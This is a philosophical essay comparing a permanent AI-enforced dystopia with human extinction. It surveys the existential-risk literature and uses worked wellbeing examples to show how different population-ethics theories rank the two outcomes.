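# Is a permanent AI-enforced dystopia better or worse than human extinction?

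## The two outcomes and why they are usually grouped together

Existential risk research studies events that could permanently ruin humanity's future. Researchers worry about two broad kinds of ruin. Humanity could die out, or it could survive, perhaps in very large numbers, under an oppressive order that nobody can ever remove. Artificial intelligence is relevant to both, and to the second in a new way, because it might let a ruler hold power forever. Most of the literature treats the two outcomes as the same class of disaster and leaves open which is worse. During the Cold War, people argued over a smaller version of that choice under the slogan "better red than dead".

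### Permanent dystopia

A permanent dystopia is a future in which large numbers of people live under an oppressive order that neither they nor their descendants can remove. No dictatorship has come close to permanence. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), attributed this to the problem of succession. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, through famines that killed millions, and their systems softened only when successors lost the will to carry on. Caplan thought that free countries had helped to weaken that will because party officials could see that people there lived better, whereas officials in a totalitarian world state would have no free countries to compare with their own.

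AI could remove the remaining weak points. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes surveillance that might make resistance nearly impossible to organise, and autonomous weapons that might put an entire army under one person's control. A ruler with such weapons would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. An AI system could also keep pursuing the ruler's aims after the ruler's death. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) explains that those aims need not drift, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and reload the original version to check that its goals are unchanged. Caplan, writing in 2008, expected better surveillance of the public to do little to help a regime survive. He thought the real danger came from secret doubters inside the party, and that brain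 scans, genetic screening and a longer life for the leader were more likely to address it.

A permanent dystopia could be miserable, with most people leading wretched lives, or comfortable, with most people living pleasantly enough but unable to change anything. Caplan quotes the speech in Orwell's *1984* that promises "a world of fear and treachery and torment". But he also allows that drugs or genetic engineering might produce a docile population that wants to do what the government asks, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*, and a regime with such subjects would need far less brutality. According to an EA Forum entry, the philosopher Toby Ord instead sorts dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. The two divisions don't always match, because people can be miserable under an order they believe in or comfortable under one they would leave if they could.

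### Extinction

"Human extinction" also needs a careful definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity must end eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so only an early end can count as a catastrophe. The biological species does not matter in itself either, because nothing important need be lost if our descendants evolved into something else or if other beings with the same capacity for thought and feeling replaced us. Greaves therefore defines the catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. On this definition, an AI takeover that killed every human would not be extinction if the surviving machines were intelligent and sentient.

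An extinction event that kills everyone would cut short some eight billion lives and prevent all later ones. If people instead stopped having children, nobody would die early and only the later lives would be missing, though the last generation might have a hard old age. This difference matters a great deal to some philosophers. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) reports Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's view that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would go unborn. Someone could reasonably prefer extinction through childlessness to a permanent dystopia, yet prefer the dystopia to everyone being killed. To isolate the loss of the future, Greaves asks what would be lost if humanity went "immediately, but painlessly, extinct".

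It is harder to be sure that a regime is permanent than that extinction is. Greaves notes that even after a global takeover that looked certain to last, an observer could not rule out that it would be short-lived. A regime that only looks permanent leaves some chance of liberation, so someone who thinks a truly permanent one is worse than extinction might still prefer it to extinction.

### Wellbeing and the neutral level

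Axiology, the part of ethics that ranks outcomes as better or worse, does not determine what anyone is permitted to do about them. So a person can consistently hold that a permanent dystopia would be worse than extinction and that killing everyone to prevent it would be wrong.

Most theories of value give a large place to wellbeing, meaning how good a life is for the person who lives it. Philosophers have three standard accounts of what wellbeing consists of. Hedonists count pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists count how far people get what they want. Objective-list theorists count certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship or the appreciation of beauty, whether or not the person wants them.

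A prisoner in Orwell's state has a bad life according to hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory. Huxley's citizens have plenty of pleasure, and the state has shaped their desires to fit what it provides, so a hedonist and a desire theorist may both rate their lives above those of many free people now alive. An objective-list theorist who counts autonomy as a good will rate them lower, possibly much lower.

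Wellbeing also needs a zero point. At the neutral level a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. MacAskill and Assadi gloss zero wellbeing as the condition in which you would, on average, be indifferent between living and being unconscious. A life can fall far short of what it might have been and still lie above that level. The difference is easy to overlook, and a good deal turns on it, because extinction adds no further lives at all, good or bad. A regime that robs its subjects of nine tenths of the happiness they could have had may still leave them with lives worth living. A regime of torture does not. (How to get from single lives to a verdict on whole futures is a further dispute, and theories of population ethics give conflicting answers.)

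### How the literature came to group them

The grouping goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which asked how much a utilitarian should mind a delay in settling space. Even on his most conservative estimate, each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. Yet galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades barely reduces the total, while a failure to settle at all loses everything. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He counted as existential any risk that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition covers both extinction and dystopia because each forfeits the same vast potential,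 and the difference between them looks small compared with that loss.

Bostrom's argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, which a dystopia would violate. He reasoned that any civilisation able to settle our supercluster of galaxies could probably also provide the minimum conditions for a good life. A permanent tyranny would have the same ability but might not choose to use it.

Ten years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept both halves of the definition and divided existential risks into four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity never attains the most advanced technology possible; "flawed realization", in which it attains that technology but puts it to dismal use; and ruin after a good start. A permanent dystopia could count as stagnation, if a stable global regime blocked new technology, or as flawed realization.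 Bostrom called the other three classes "of comparable seriousness" to extinction because they could involve similarly enormous losses of expected value. He put the potential loss at 10¹⁶ lives or more, even if humanity never left the Earth.

From this Bostrom drew a rule he named Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it only as a rule of thumb. He also wrote that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, because one might be beneficial if it pre-empted a worse one. This allows for some existential catastrophes being worse than others, but he did not rank them.

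Caplan comes closer to ranking the two outcomes, and people sometimes cite him as if he had. He writes that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", but the remark is tentative, and the long Orwell quotation that follows it describes a miserable dystopia, not the docile one he had sketched a few pages earlier. Elsewhere in the chapter he says that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. This is consistent with the first remark, because someone who thought tyranny several times worse than extinction could still accept a small chance of it to avoid certain doom. In an Econlib post about the chapter, Caplan called totalitarianism "the greater threat" compared with the dangers that a world government might guard against, but a threat can be greater because it is more likely, so this does not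 rank the outcomes either.

80,000 Hours describes stable totalitarianism as a fate as bad as extinction or even worse, because millions or billions of people would be stuck in it with very little hope of recovery. That lack of hope is a good reason to think a permanent tyranny is worse than a temporary one, but not by itself a reason to think permanent tyranny is worse than extinction.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and "unrecoverable dystopia", his name for the third category and the one most authors now use. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Taken literally, "little or no value" means zero or slightly above it, which would make dystopia roughly equal to extinction or a little better. Those words describe a drab, stunted world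 much better than they describe Orwell's, and "terrible" suggests a value well below zero.

### Objections to the grouping

Greaves shows how the grouping became part of the definition of "existential catastrophe". Authors who want the term to cover more than extinction can define it as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This definition works only if premature extinction is extremely bad. Greaves lists several groups who doubt that it is: people who think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, people who give strong priority to reducing suffering, and people who believe that humans do more harm to animals than their own lives are worth. For them, the definition covers the wrong events, or none worth worrying about. Yet Greaves expects that many of them would still count a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe, and they would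 need a benchmark other than extinction to do so.

Accepting the benchmark leads to a related problem. Under one definition that Greaves considers, a catastrophe is any event that loses a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where that value is whatever painless extinction would destroy. Extinction therefore loses exactly 100% by definition. A comfortable dystopia might lose 80%, and a miserable one could lose 150%, because it would be worse than an empty world. All three losses are large enough to qualify, so calling a dystopia a catastrophe doesn't establish whether it is better or worse than extinction.

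Cremer and Kemp object to the grouping on broader grounds. They would separate "extinction ethics", which asks what is good or bad about human extinction, from "existential ethics", which asks what is good or bad about different forms of society. Their best example is a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's classification puts that future in the same category as extinction by nuclear war, and Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent. They are surely right, although "comparable seriousness" is a weaker claim than equivalence. But the society in their example is benign, and the case for separate treatment is less clear for a cruel one. They also argue that nobody can identify a dystopia without first saying what is valuable, and suggest starting with dystopias that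 most theories of value would reject. Studying the two subjects separately would make assumptions about value easier to see, but anyone who has to choose between a risk of tyranny and a risk of extinction must eventually compare them on the same scale.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that the grouping is harmless in practice if almost all futures are either near-worthless or near-best and we can't produce anything in between. They call this assumption Dichotomy and reject it. One of their counterexamples is a dictator with a perfectly stable global regime, who could aim for the best possible world, the worst, or anything else. We can't assume that a long-lived dictator would eventually pursue what is good, since the dictator might learn what it is and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

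They illustrate the cost of ignoring the middle ground with a choice about world government. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would cut that risk to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. Set the value of the future without such a government at 1 and the value of extinction at 0. Then:

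- without the world government, expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99;
- with it, expected value is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of such a world government into two parts. The gain from greater safety is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the loss from a worse future is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The net effect is −0.04, but following Maxipok would still mean choosing the world government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as a catastrophe and so has no weight under the rule. On these figures, the government would be worth having only if the extinction risk without it were above 5%.

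Defenders of Maxipok can reasonably reply that Bostrom never claimed his rule held in every case, so one counterexample does not refute it. The 5% figure may also be unusual. One reader of the paper suggested that most of the things we could lock in, if they moved us away from the best outcomes at all, would leave a future less than 10% as good as it could have been. Such lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean avoiding them. The suggestion may be right, but nobody has good evidence on how lock-ins are distributed.

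It would restore Maxipok as a guide to priorities but would not help with the choice between dystopia and extinction, because "less than 10% as good" has no lower limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which all the resources of the solar system sustain beings in excruciating pain, and they assume that a painless end would be better. Suppose the world government in their example left the rest of the future unharmed but replaced the 1% risk of extinction with a 1% risk of permanent dystopia. The two policies would be equal under Maxipok. If the dystopia were worth 0.05, expected value would rise slightly, from 0.99 to 0.9905. If it were worth −1, as far below an empty world as a good future is above it, expected value would fall to 0.98.

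## Theories that compare outcomes by wellbeing

Population ethics has several rival theories of how individual lives determine the value of a whole future, and an invented example shows how much they differ.

Suppose extinction leaves no future lives, so its value is 0. Under the dystopia, a trillion more people live. Of these, 90% have drab but tolerable lives, at a wellbeing of +5, and 10% have lives they would be better off without, at −30. In a free future, the same number of people live at an average of +50, with nobody below zero. The table gives values per life, so the totals are a trillion times larger.

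| Theory | What a life at wellbeing w adds | Dystopia | Free future | Dystopia compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | w | +1.5 | +50 | Better |
| Critical-level view (level 3) | w − 3 | −1.5 | +47 | Worse |
| Double weight on lives below zero | w, or 2w if w is negative | −1.5 | +50 | Worse |
| Asymmetry | 0, or w if w is negative | −3 | 0 | Worse |
| Narrow person-affecting view | w if the person is alive now, otherwise 0 | Depends on people now alive | Depends on people now alive | Depends on how extinction happens |

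The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of people in the dystopia are wretched. If their wellbeing stays at −30 and everyone else's at +5, the dystopia is worse than extinction on the total view once more than one person in seven (about 14.3%) is wretched. The threshold drops to 7.7% if bad lives count double, or to 5.7% on a critical-level view with the level set at 3. On the asymmetry, which gives no weight to adding good lives, a single life at −30 makes the dystopia worse than extinction.

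### The total view

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of all the wellbeing in it. The dystopia comes to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−30) = +1.5 per life, which is better than extinction, at zero, but only 3% of the value of the free future. Extinction would lose 100% of that value and the dystopia 97%, so someone who holds this view can reasonably treat them as about equally disastrous, as Bostrom did.

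The total view is attractive because it is simple. If a happy life is good, then adding another is also good, however many there already are. As Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), this directly explains why extinction would be so bad, since most of the loss consists of people who would never be born.

The standard objection to the total view is that it implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any world of very happy people, there is a better world with far more people whose lives are all barely worth living. In the example, a dystopia of 34 trillion people would be better than a free future of one trillion. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) collects the replies. People are bad at imagining very large numbers, and they tend to hear "barely worth living" as "bad".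 Proofs also show that no theory can satisfy every principle that seems obvious, so avoiding the repugnant conclusion means giving up another of those principles.

These are decent replies to Parfit's case, in which every life is worth living. The dystopia is a harder case, because 3.4 trillion of its 34 trillion people would have wellbeing far below zero. The total view also implies the "very repugnant conclusion" that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any number of miserable ones. The point about large numbers helps less here, because 3.4 trillion wretched lives are as hard to imagine as 30 trillion tolerable ones.

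### Despotism as the price of survival

Tännsjö (2021), in *Who Cares?*, accepts the repugnant conclusion. He would choose an indefinite continuation of humanity at a level where life is just worth living over a happy ending for ten billion people, as long as the sum of happiness increased. He also draws a political lesson from the total view. He thinks states will not stop global heating by negotiation, because each gains by leaving the effort to the others, and that there is too little time to build a global democracy. So he puts his hope in a global despotism to keep the remaining carbon in the ground. He also argues that evolution has made most people moderately happy, because happiness keeps them going.

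But Tännsjö's despotism is enlightened, and people would endure it only "for a while". Their hardship would make a long and good future possible, whereas a permanent despotism has no benefit beyond the lives that people lead under it. On the total view, those lives alone can make it better than extinction. Tännsjö does not discuss the permanent case, but his premises imply that the dystopia in the example would be better than extinction, and that it would be worse than extinction if the despot made one person in five wretched.

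Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, starts from a similar estimate of the stakes. If the population stays at eight billion for a million years and each person lives 80 years, there will be 100 trillion future lives, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper, and people can use almost all of it to cause harm. Huemer infers that one person will eventually be able to destroy everyone, and that among eight billion people somebody will want to. Controls on particular technologies may fail because nobody can foresee every threat, and defence usually costs more than attack. The remaining option is constant monitoring of everyone, including government officials.

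Huemer presents this as a problem he would like solved, and he ends his list of solutions with a blank entry that he asks readers to fill in. He says there is no interesting argument for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government, so he has in mind a society that is closely watched but not cruel, and its people might live well above +5. One reader objected that the state has historically been the best tool for ruining whole peoples. Huemer agreed but replied, correctly, that the state's record does not reduce the danger from individuals. Still, if total surveillance makes a permanent dystopia more likely, nobody can judge whether it is worth the risk without first deciding how bad such a dystopia would be.

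### Critical levels

On a critical-level view, each life contributes its wellbeing minus a fixed level c, so the value of an outcome is (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c). If c is 3, each person at +5 adds 2 and each person at −30 subtracts 33. With 90% of people at +5 and 10% at −30, the average contribution is −1.5 per person.

The best argument for a critical level is that it blocks the repugnant conclusion, since lives barely above zero no longer add anything. It also favours long lives over short ones. As Mogensen explains, one life with a total wellbeing of 10 is better than two half-length lives with 5 each. This could matter a great deal in a dystopia of digital minds. He discusses economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy in which copies of human minds do most of the work, each existing for minutes or hours. Lives that short would probably all fall below the critical level,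 so on this view such a future could be a catastrophe even if every copy enjoyed its life.

The main objection is the "sadistic conclusion". With c at 3, adding 34 people at +2 makes the world worse by 34, while adding one person at −30 makes it worse by only 33, so adding the miserable person would be better. Tännsjö finds this absurd. Chappell and colleagues reply that the name is unfair, because the theory implies that mildly good lives are slightly bad, not that misery is ever good. They are right about the name, but the ranking is still hard to accept.

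They think a critical range works better. Adding a life above the range makes the outcome better, and adding one below it makes the outcome worse. Adding one inside the range makes the outcome neither better nor worse, but not equally good either. If the range runs from 0 to 3, the dystopia is worth +1.5 per life measured from the bottom and −1.5 from the top, so it is neither better nor worse than extinction, nor equally good. This may be the right answer for such a borderline future, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the two.

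The average view, on which only average wellbeing matters, works like a critical-level view whose level is the average wellbeing of everyone who has lived so far. If past lives averaged +10, a trillion lives at +1.5 would lower the average, and extinction would be better. If wild animals count and most of them have had bad lives, the average so far may be negative, and the dystopia would raise it. Few philosophers accept the average view, because it implies that adding people who are tortured can improve a world if the people already in it suffer slightly more.

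### People who do not exist yet

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. The narrowest version, which Greaves and Ord call presentist in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, counts only people alive now. The trillion future people therefore don't count, and the verdict depends on how extinction happens. Suppose the eight billion people alive would each have +20 of wellbeing still to come if left alone, but +1.5 on average under the regime. Killing everyone painlessly would leave them with 0, so the dystopia would be slightly better. If people stopped having children instead, those now alive would keep most of their +20, and extinction would be much better than the dystopia.

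Few people can accept that a future person's torture doesn't make an outcome worse, so many add the asymmetry: adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse, but adding a happy one does not make it better. This fits what most people believe about having children. Hardly anyone thinks a couple must have a child because the child would be happy, but a couple would have a strong reason not to have a child they knew would live in agony. In its simple form, the asymmetry adds up only the lives with wellbeing below zero, so the dystopia scores 0.1 × (−30) = −3.

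Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem. A new regime changes who meets whom and when, so within a few generations it changes who is born. The people at +5 in the dystopia would never have existed in the free future, so the dystopia is not worse for them. Narrow person-affecting views therefore imply that nothing is lost when people at +5 come into existence instead of different people at +50, which is very hard to believe. Wide person-affecting views avoid this implication by holding that creating people is optional, but that it is wrong to create worse-off people when one could create better-off people instead. Thornley (2024) argues in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that neither version works, because narrow views have implausible implications in one expanded form of the problem and wide views face difficulties in another.

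The figure of −3 assumes that something neutral plus something bad must be bad. Mogensen argues that people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny this. If a world contains one person at +5, adding two more at +1 each does not make it worse, because both have lives worth living. Changing the two new people's levels to −1 and +5 is then plausibly an improvement, since one loses 2 and the other gains 4. So adding one miserable person and one happy person need not make the world worse, even though the happy life counts for nothing on its own.

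The same reasoning can be applied to the dystopia. A trillion people at +1 would be no worse than extinction. Compared with that world, nine in every ten people in the dystopia are better off by 4 and the tenth is worse off by 31. The nine gain 36 in total, which outweighs the loss, so on a simple sum the dystopia is an improvement and therefore no worse than extinction. But many people drawn to the asymmetry would not call it an improvement to ruin one person's life to make nine others slightly more comfortable, so they can still rank the dystopia below extinction.

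The asymmetry also weakens a reassurance that Ord gives in *The Precipice*. He grants that some theories give no weight to the loss of future people, but says nearly all of them agree that it is important to prevent other catastrophes, such as an irrevocable collapse of civilisation. Since most threats of extinction are also threats of collapse, he thinks the disagreement makes little practical difference. Aird, in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, objects that this argument covers collapse but not dystopia. Survivors of a collapse might well have lives worth living, so someone who accepts the asymmetry might not mind a collapse much, and would concentrate on preventing dystopias and other futures full of suffering. Aird finds something like the total view very plausible and still gives priority to reducing existential risk. The objection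 is sound nonetheless, and Huemer's case makes it more serious, because total surveillance could lower the risk of extinction while raising the risk of dystopia.

### Giving suffering more weight

Another option is to count every life but give bad lives more weight. The value is then f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ), where, in the example, f leaves good lives as they are and doubles bad ones. The dystopia gets 4.5 − 6 = −1.5, which is worse than extinction. Prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, has a similar effect. Supporters of such views can argue that relieving misery seems more urgent than adding to happiness, and Mogensen knows of nobody who holds the reverse. A weakness is that there is no obvious way to choose the weight, and the result depends on it, since a factor of 1.5 instead of 2 would make the dystopia exactly as good as extinction.

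A much stronger view is that some suffering is so deep that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that this follows from beliefs many people already hold:

- Enough tortured lives are worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
- Any number of good lives can be outweighed by enough lives that fall just short of being worth living.

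The belief about torture, together with some standard assumptions about ranking populations, implies that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. For any population of good lives, however large and happy, adding it along with enough slightly bad lives would be worse than adding no one. Replacing those slightly bad lives with one tortured life would be worse still, so adding the good lives and one tortured life is also worse than adding no one.

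Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. He thinks its biggest drawback is that it seems to favour extinction, since a long future will almost certainly contain someone in torment. One reply is that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. This may be a reason to prefer a free future to extinction, but it gives little support to a dystopia in which the best lives are at +5 and the worst are far worse than slightly bad.

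Critics often object that suffering-focused views favour an empty world. The philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, and pointed out that someone who cared only about minimising suffering should approve of it. *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, replies that a person can believe both that happiness never outweighs extreme suffering and that killing is very bad in itself. It also questions whether an empty world would be bad at all if it came about through universal, voluntary childlessness, which involves no killing.

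The charge matters less here than in most debates about extinction. People are shocked by a preference for an empty world over a good one, and giving bad lives double weight does not lead to that preference, because the free future still gets +50. Preferring an empty world to a dystopia is much less strange. The charge does apply to antinatalism, which *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes as the position that extinction would be better even if everyone born later would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. An antinatalist ranks both the dystopia and paradise below extinction.

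### A chance of escape

All these figures apply only if the regime is permanent. Suppose instead that it has a 5% chance of falling at the start, followed by the free future. With double weight on bad lives, the expected value per life rises from −1.5 to 0.95 × (−1.5) + 0.05 × 50, or about +1.1, so the dystopia becomes better than extinction. A 3% chance would be just enough, because the free future is so good and the dystopia only slightly bad. If the regime kept everyone at −30, the chance of escape would have to be above 54%.

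The timing of liberation also matters. If it could come only after half of the trillion people had lived and died, a 5% chance of it would leave the result at −0.2, still below extinction. On the asymmetry, even a high chance of escape could not make the dystopia better than extinction. The free future is worth 0 at best, so a 5% chance of it only moves the dystopia from −3 to −2.85, and happy generations after liberation don't make up for the miserable ones before it.

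Attitudes to risk can reverse the result too. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people should be very cautious when they gamble with the welfare of future generations, giving good but unlikely outcomes less weight than their probability. If one squares the probability, a common way to model such caution, the 5% chance counts as 0.25% and the double-weight result falls back to about −1.4. Mogensen doubts that caution makes so much difference, because anyone who cares about total welfare is also unsure how much happiness and suffering there is in the rest of the universe. Accounting for that uncertainty tends to bring a cautious person's choices closer to those based on ordinary expected value.

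### Uncertainty between the theories

Nobody can be certain which of these theories is right. Greaves and Ord favour treating this like any other uncertainty, by multiplying the value that each theory assigns by one's confidence in the theory and adding up the results. They think this is better than following one's favourite theory. A person with 10% confidence in their favourite, and less in each of many others, could end up choosing something they were 90% sure was much worse.

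With equal confidence in the total view, the critical level of 3, double weight and the asymmetry, the dystopia scores (1.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 − 3) ÷ 4, or about −1.1, and the free future about +37. If the other three views share the remaining confidence equally, the dystopia beats extinction only when confidence in the total view exceeds 57%. Uncertainty lowers the scores because the serious alternatives to the total view mostly give lower values than it does. Mogensen knows of no plausible theory that values each life independently and sets the critical level below zero. Uncertainty makes little difference to a future at +50, but it is easily enough to move one at +1.5 below zero.

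The size of the future can change this. Greaves and Ord show that, as the number of lives grows, the total and critical-level views come to dominate the calculation even for someone who thinks them unlikely. Suppose a person is 99% sure that only people now alive matter, gives the total view 1%, and must choose between the dystopia and extinction through childlessness. The regime would lower the wellbeing of each of eight billion people by 18.5, a loss of about 147 billion when weighted by 99%. The trillion future lives are worth 1.5 trillion on the total view, or 15 billion when weighted by 1%, so extinction ranks higher. With Huemer's 100 trillion future lives, the 15 billion becomes 1.5 trillion and the dystopia ranks far higher, even though the person is almost sure that extinction is better. Greaves and Ord admit that some readers will think results like this refute the method, and they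 have some sympathy with that reaction.

The calculation also needs a common unit of value, and there may not be one. Greaves and Ord compare four people with an average wellbeing of 50 to sixteen people with an average of 25. The larger group is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so it comes out better overall if both views get equal confidence. But the average view does not fix the size of its unit. Multiplying its values by a million would change none of its rankings, but the smaller group would then come out better overall.

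William MacAskill and colleagues have proposed rescaling the theories so that each has the same spread of values across the available options. Mogensen points out that, when there are only two options, this makes the difference in value between them equally large under every theory. The number of future lives then stops mattering, and the person chooses whichever outcome they think is more likely to be better. Someone 99% sure that only people alive now count would choose extinction through childlessness over the dystopia, whether the future held a trillion lives or 100 trillion.

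## Arguments from freedom, dignity and the survival of humanity

On total, critical-level and person-affecting views, the value of a future depends on how good or bad the lives in it are for the people who live them. Pluralists think that other things, such as freedom, justice or achievement, also make an outcome better or worse. They can agree that most people under a permanent dystopia have lives worth living and still rank it below extinction. In the earlier example, where the average life is worth +1.5, they would have to subtract more than 1.5 units per life for the lack of freedom. If a kinder regime raised the average to +20, they would have to subtract more than 20.

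### Is unfreedom bad, or only the lack of a good?

If freedom is a good and unfreedom is merely its absence, then neither the dystopia nor an empty world has any freedom, and any surplus of wellbeing makes the dystopia better. Unfreedom can make a world worse than an empty one only if it is bad in itself, as pain is bad in itself and not just a lack of pleasure.

There is a fair case that being under another person's power is bad in itself, apart from any options it takes away. If nobody can leave either of two islands, one because of the sea and the other because of a ruler's patrol boats, the islanders have the same options. Many people would still say that something is wrong on the second island that isn't wrong on the first, because one person there has power over everyone else. An empty world would not contain that wrong. AI enforcement complicates the case, though. If the ruler died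 long ago and unconscious machines still carry out the orders, no living person has power over the islanders, and the patrol boats seem more like the sea. A pluralist could reply that the ruler wronged all the later generations in advance.

The comparison with extinction also depends on whether the harm of lost freedom grows with the population. A harm counted for each unfree life does, so adding more people at the same average never changes the ranking. Humanity's loss of control over its own future could instead be counted as a single harm of fixed size. If that harm were 10 trillion units, a dystopia of one trillion people at an average of +1.5 would be worse than extinction, but one of ten trillion people at the same average would be better.

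Pluralists also have to avoid counting the same loss twice. On an objective-list theory that includes autonomy, being unfree already lowers a person's wellbeing, so pluralists can add only a loss that goes beyond the harm to that person.

### Contented subjects

Huxley's citizens are the hardest test for arguments from freedom, because they don't feel its loss. Suppose the state secretly reads a woman's letters all her life, and she never finds out or suffers for it. Most people think the state has wronged her, so a loss can matter even if nobody feels it. But hardly anyone would conclude that it would have been better if she had never been born. The example supports ranking a contented dystopia below an equally happy free world, but it does little to show that extinction would be better than the dystopia.

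Most people who have ever lived had little say in who ruled them. If unfreedom outweighed a contented life, it would be regrettable that a happy peasant under an absolute monarch ever existed, which is hard to accept. A pluralist can answer that the peasant's descendants might become free, whereas the descendants of people in the dystopia never will. This difference is real, but it concerns humanity's history as a whole, so it is better counted as a single loss than as a loss in every life. Unfreedom could easily make a drab dystopia at +1.5 worse than extinction, but the case is much weaker for a contented one at +20.

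### Freedom that wellbeing cannot buy

Some people will object to trading freedom against wellbeing. But if no amount of wellbeing can make up for any unfreedom, even the free future is probably worse than extinction, because every long future will probably include someone held captive unjustly. Views on which no happiness can outweigh extreme suffering have the same problem. Someone could avoid it by giving freedom this priority only when nobody is free, but then letting one small town govern itself could change a world regime from worse than extinction to better than extinction.

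A more plausible option is to count good lives only if the people living them are free, but to count bad lives regardless. A contented dystopia then has a value of zero, the same as extinction, and the dystopia in the earlier example has a value of −3, as it does on the asymmetry. The drawback is that raising an unfree person's happiness from +5 to +20 would not improve the world, which is hard to believe of any real person.

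### What a dystopia would preserve

Other values count in favour of survival. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Johann Frick applies this idea to humanity, which he thinks worth keeping for its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. As Mogensen points out, this explains why people want humanity to continue without wanting the largest possible population at any one time. It also makes the size of the dystopia's population, a trillion lives, less important, since a much smaller population would preserve humanity too.

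Whether a dystopia would preserve what Frick values depends on its methods. An Orwellian state stops its subjects from using their capacity for independent thought, but each new generation is born with it. A state that bred docile subjects through genetic engineering might remove that capacity permanently. So Frick's argument may give more reason to want the Orwellian dystopia to continue than the genetically engineered one, even though wellbeing would be higher in the engineered one.

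Mogensen doubts that the argument would support preserving humanity if the future held so much suffering that the total view favoured extinction. Cohen wanted to conserve only things that are valuable on the whole, and he excluded unjust social arrangements even if they had some value. Mogensen thinks that so much suffering would be strong evidence that humanity was not valuable on the whole. He also cites Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humanity would no longer be a special tragedy, because the species had "lost its worthy status". It seems unfair to hold a permanent tyranny's crimes against humanity in this way, because most people would be the tyranny's victims.

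People who accept the asymmetry might welcome Frick's argument, because it gives them a reason to regret extinction that does not rely on the value of adding happy people. But Mogensen again sees an obstacle. If adding people makes an outcome neither better nor worse, but not equally good either, some further good that comes with them may not be enough to make it better.

Samuel Scheffler points to particular things that people value and want to last, such as singing, friendship, family celebrations, jokes and acts of kindness. Extinction would end all of them. Even a harsh regime would probably leave some, since people can joke and make friends in prison. Traditions that depend on open disagreement, such as science and philosophy, would fare worse. They might survive in a form that people who care about them now would hate, with scholars spending their careers arguing that the regime is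 right. Someone could reasonably want such a tradition to end, but wanting friendship to end is much harder to defend.

Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as art, science, politics and sport. Thomas Hurka's version, which Mogensen discusses, treats the good as the full development of the capacities central to human nature. Nobody can develop a capacity to a negative degree, so on this view achievement has no bad counterpart. If we add up achievement over all lives, even a very dull dystopia is better than an empty world.

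Hurka, however, thinks that averaging is more plausible than adding for this kind of value. Mogensen's example is Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*. If 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average achievement of 10, and the dystopia adds a trillion people at 2, the average drops to about 2.7, so extinction would be better by this measure. Even a benign regime could have this effect, and so might a free future. Hurka suggests that an achievement is most valuable the first time and that repetitions are worth less and less, so a humanity that lasted long enough could run out of new things to do. Parfit, on the other hand, seems to have judged worlds by their highest achievements alone. A dystopia can never be worse than extinction by that standard, because later mediocrity doesn't diminish past achievements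 such as Bach's music.

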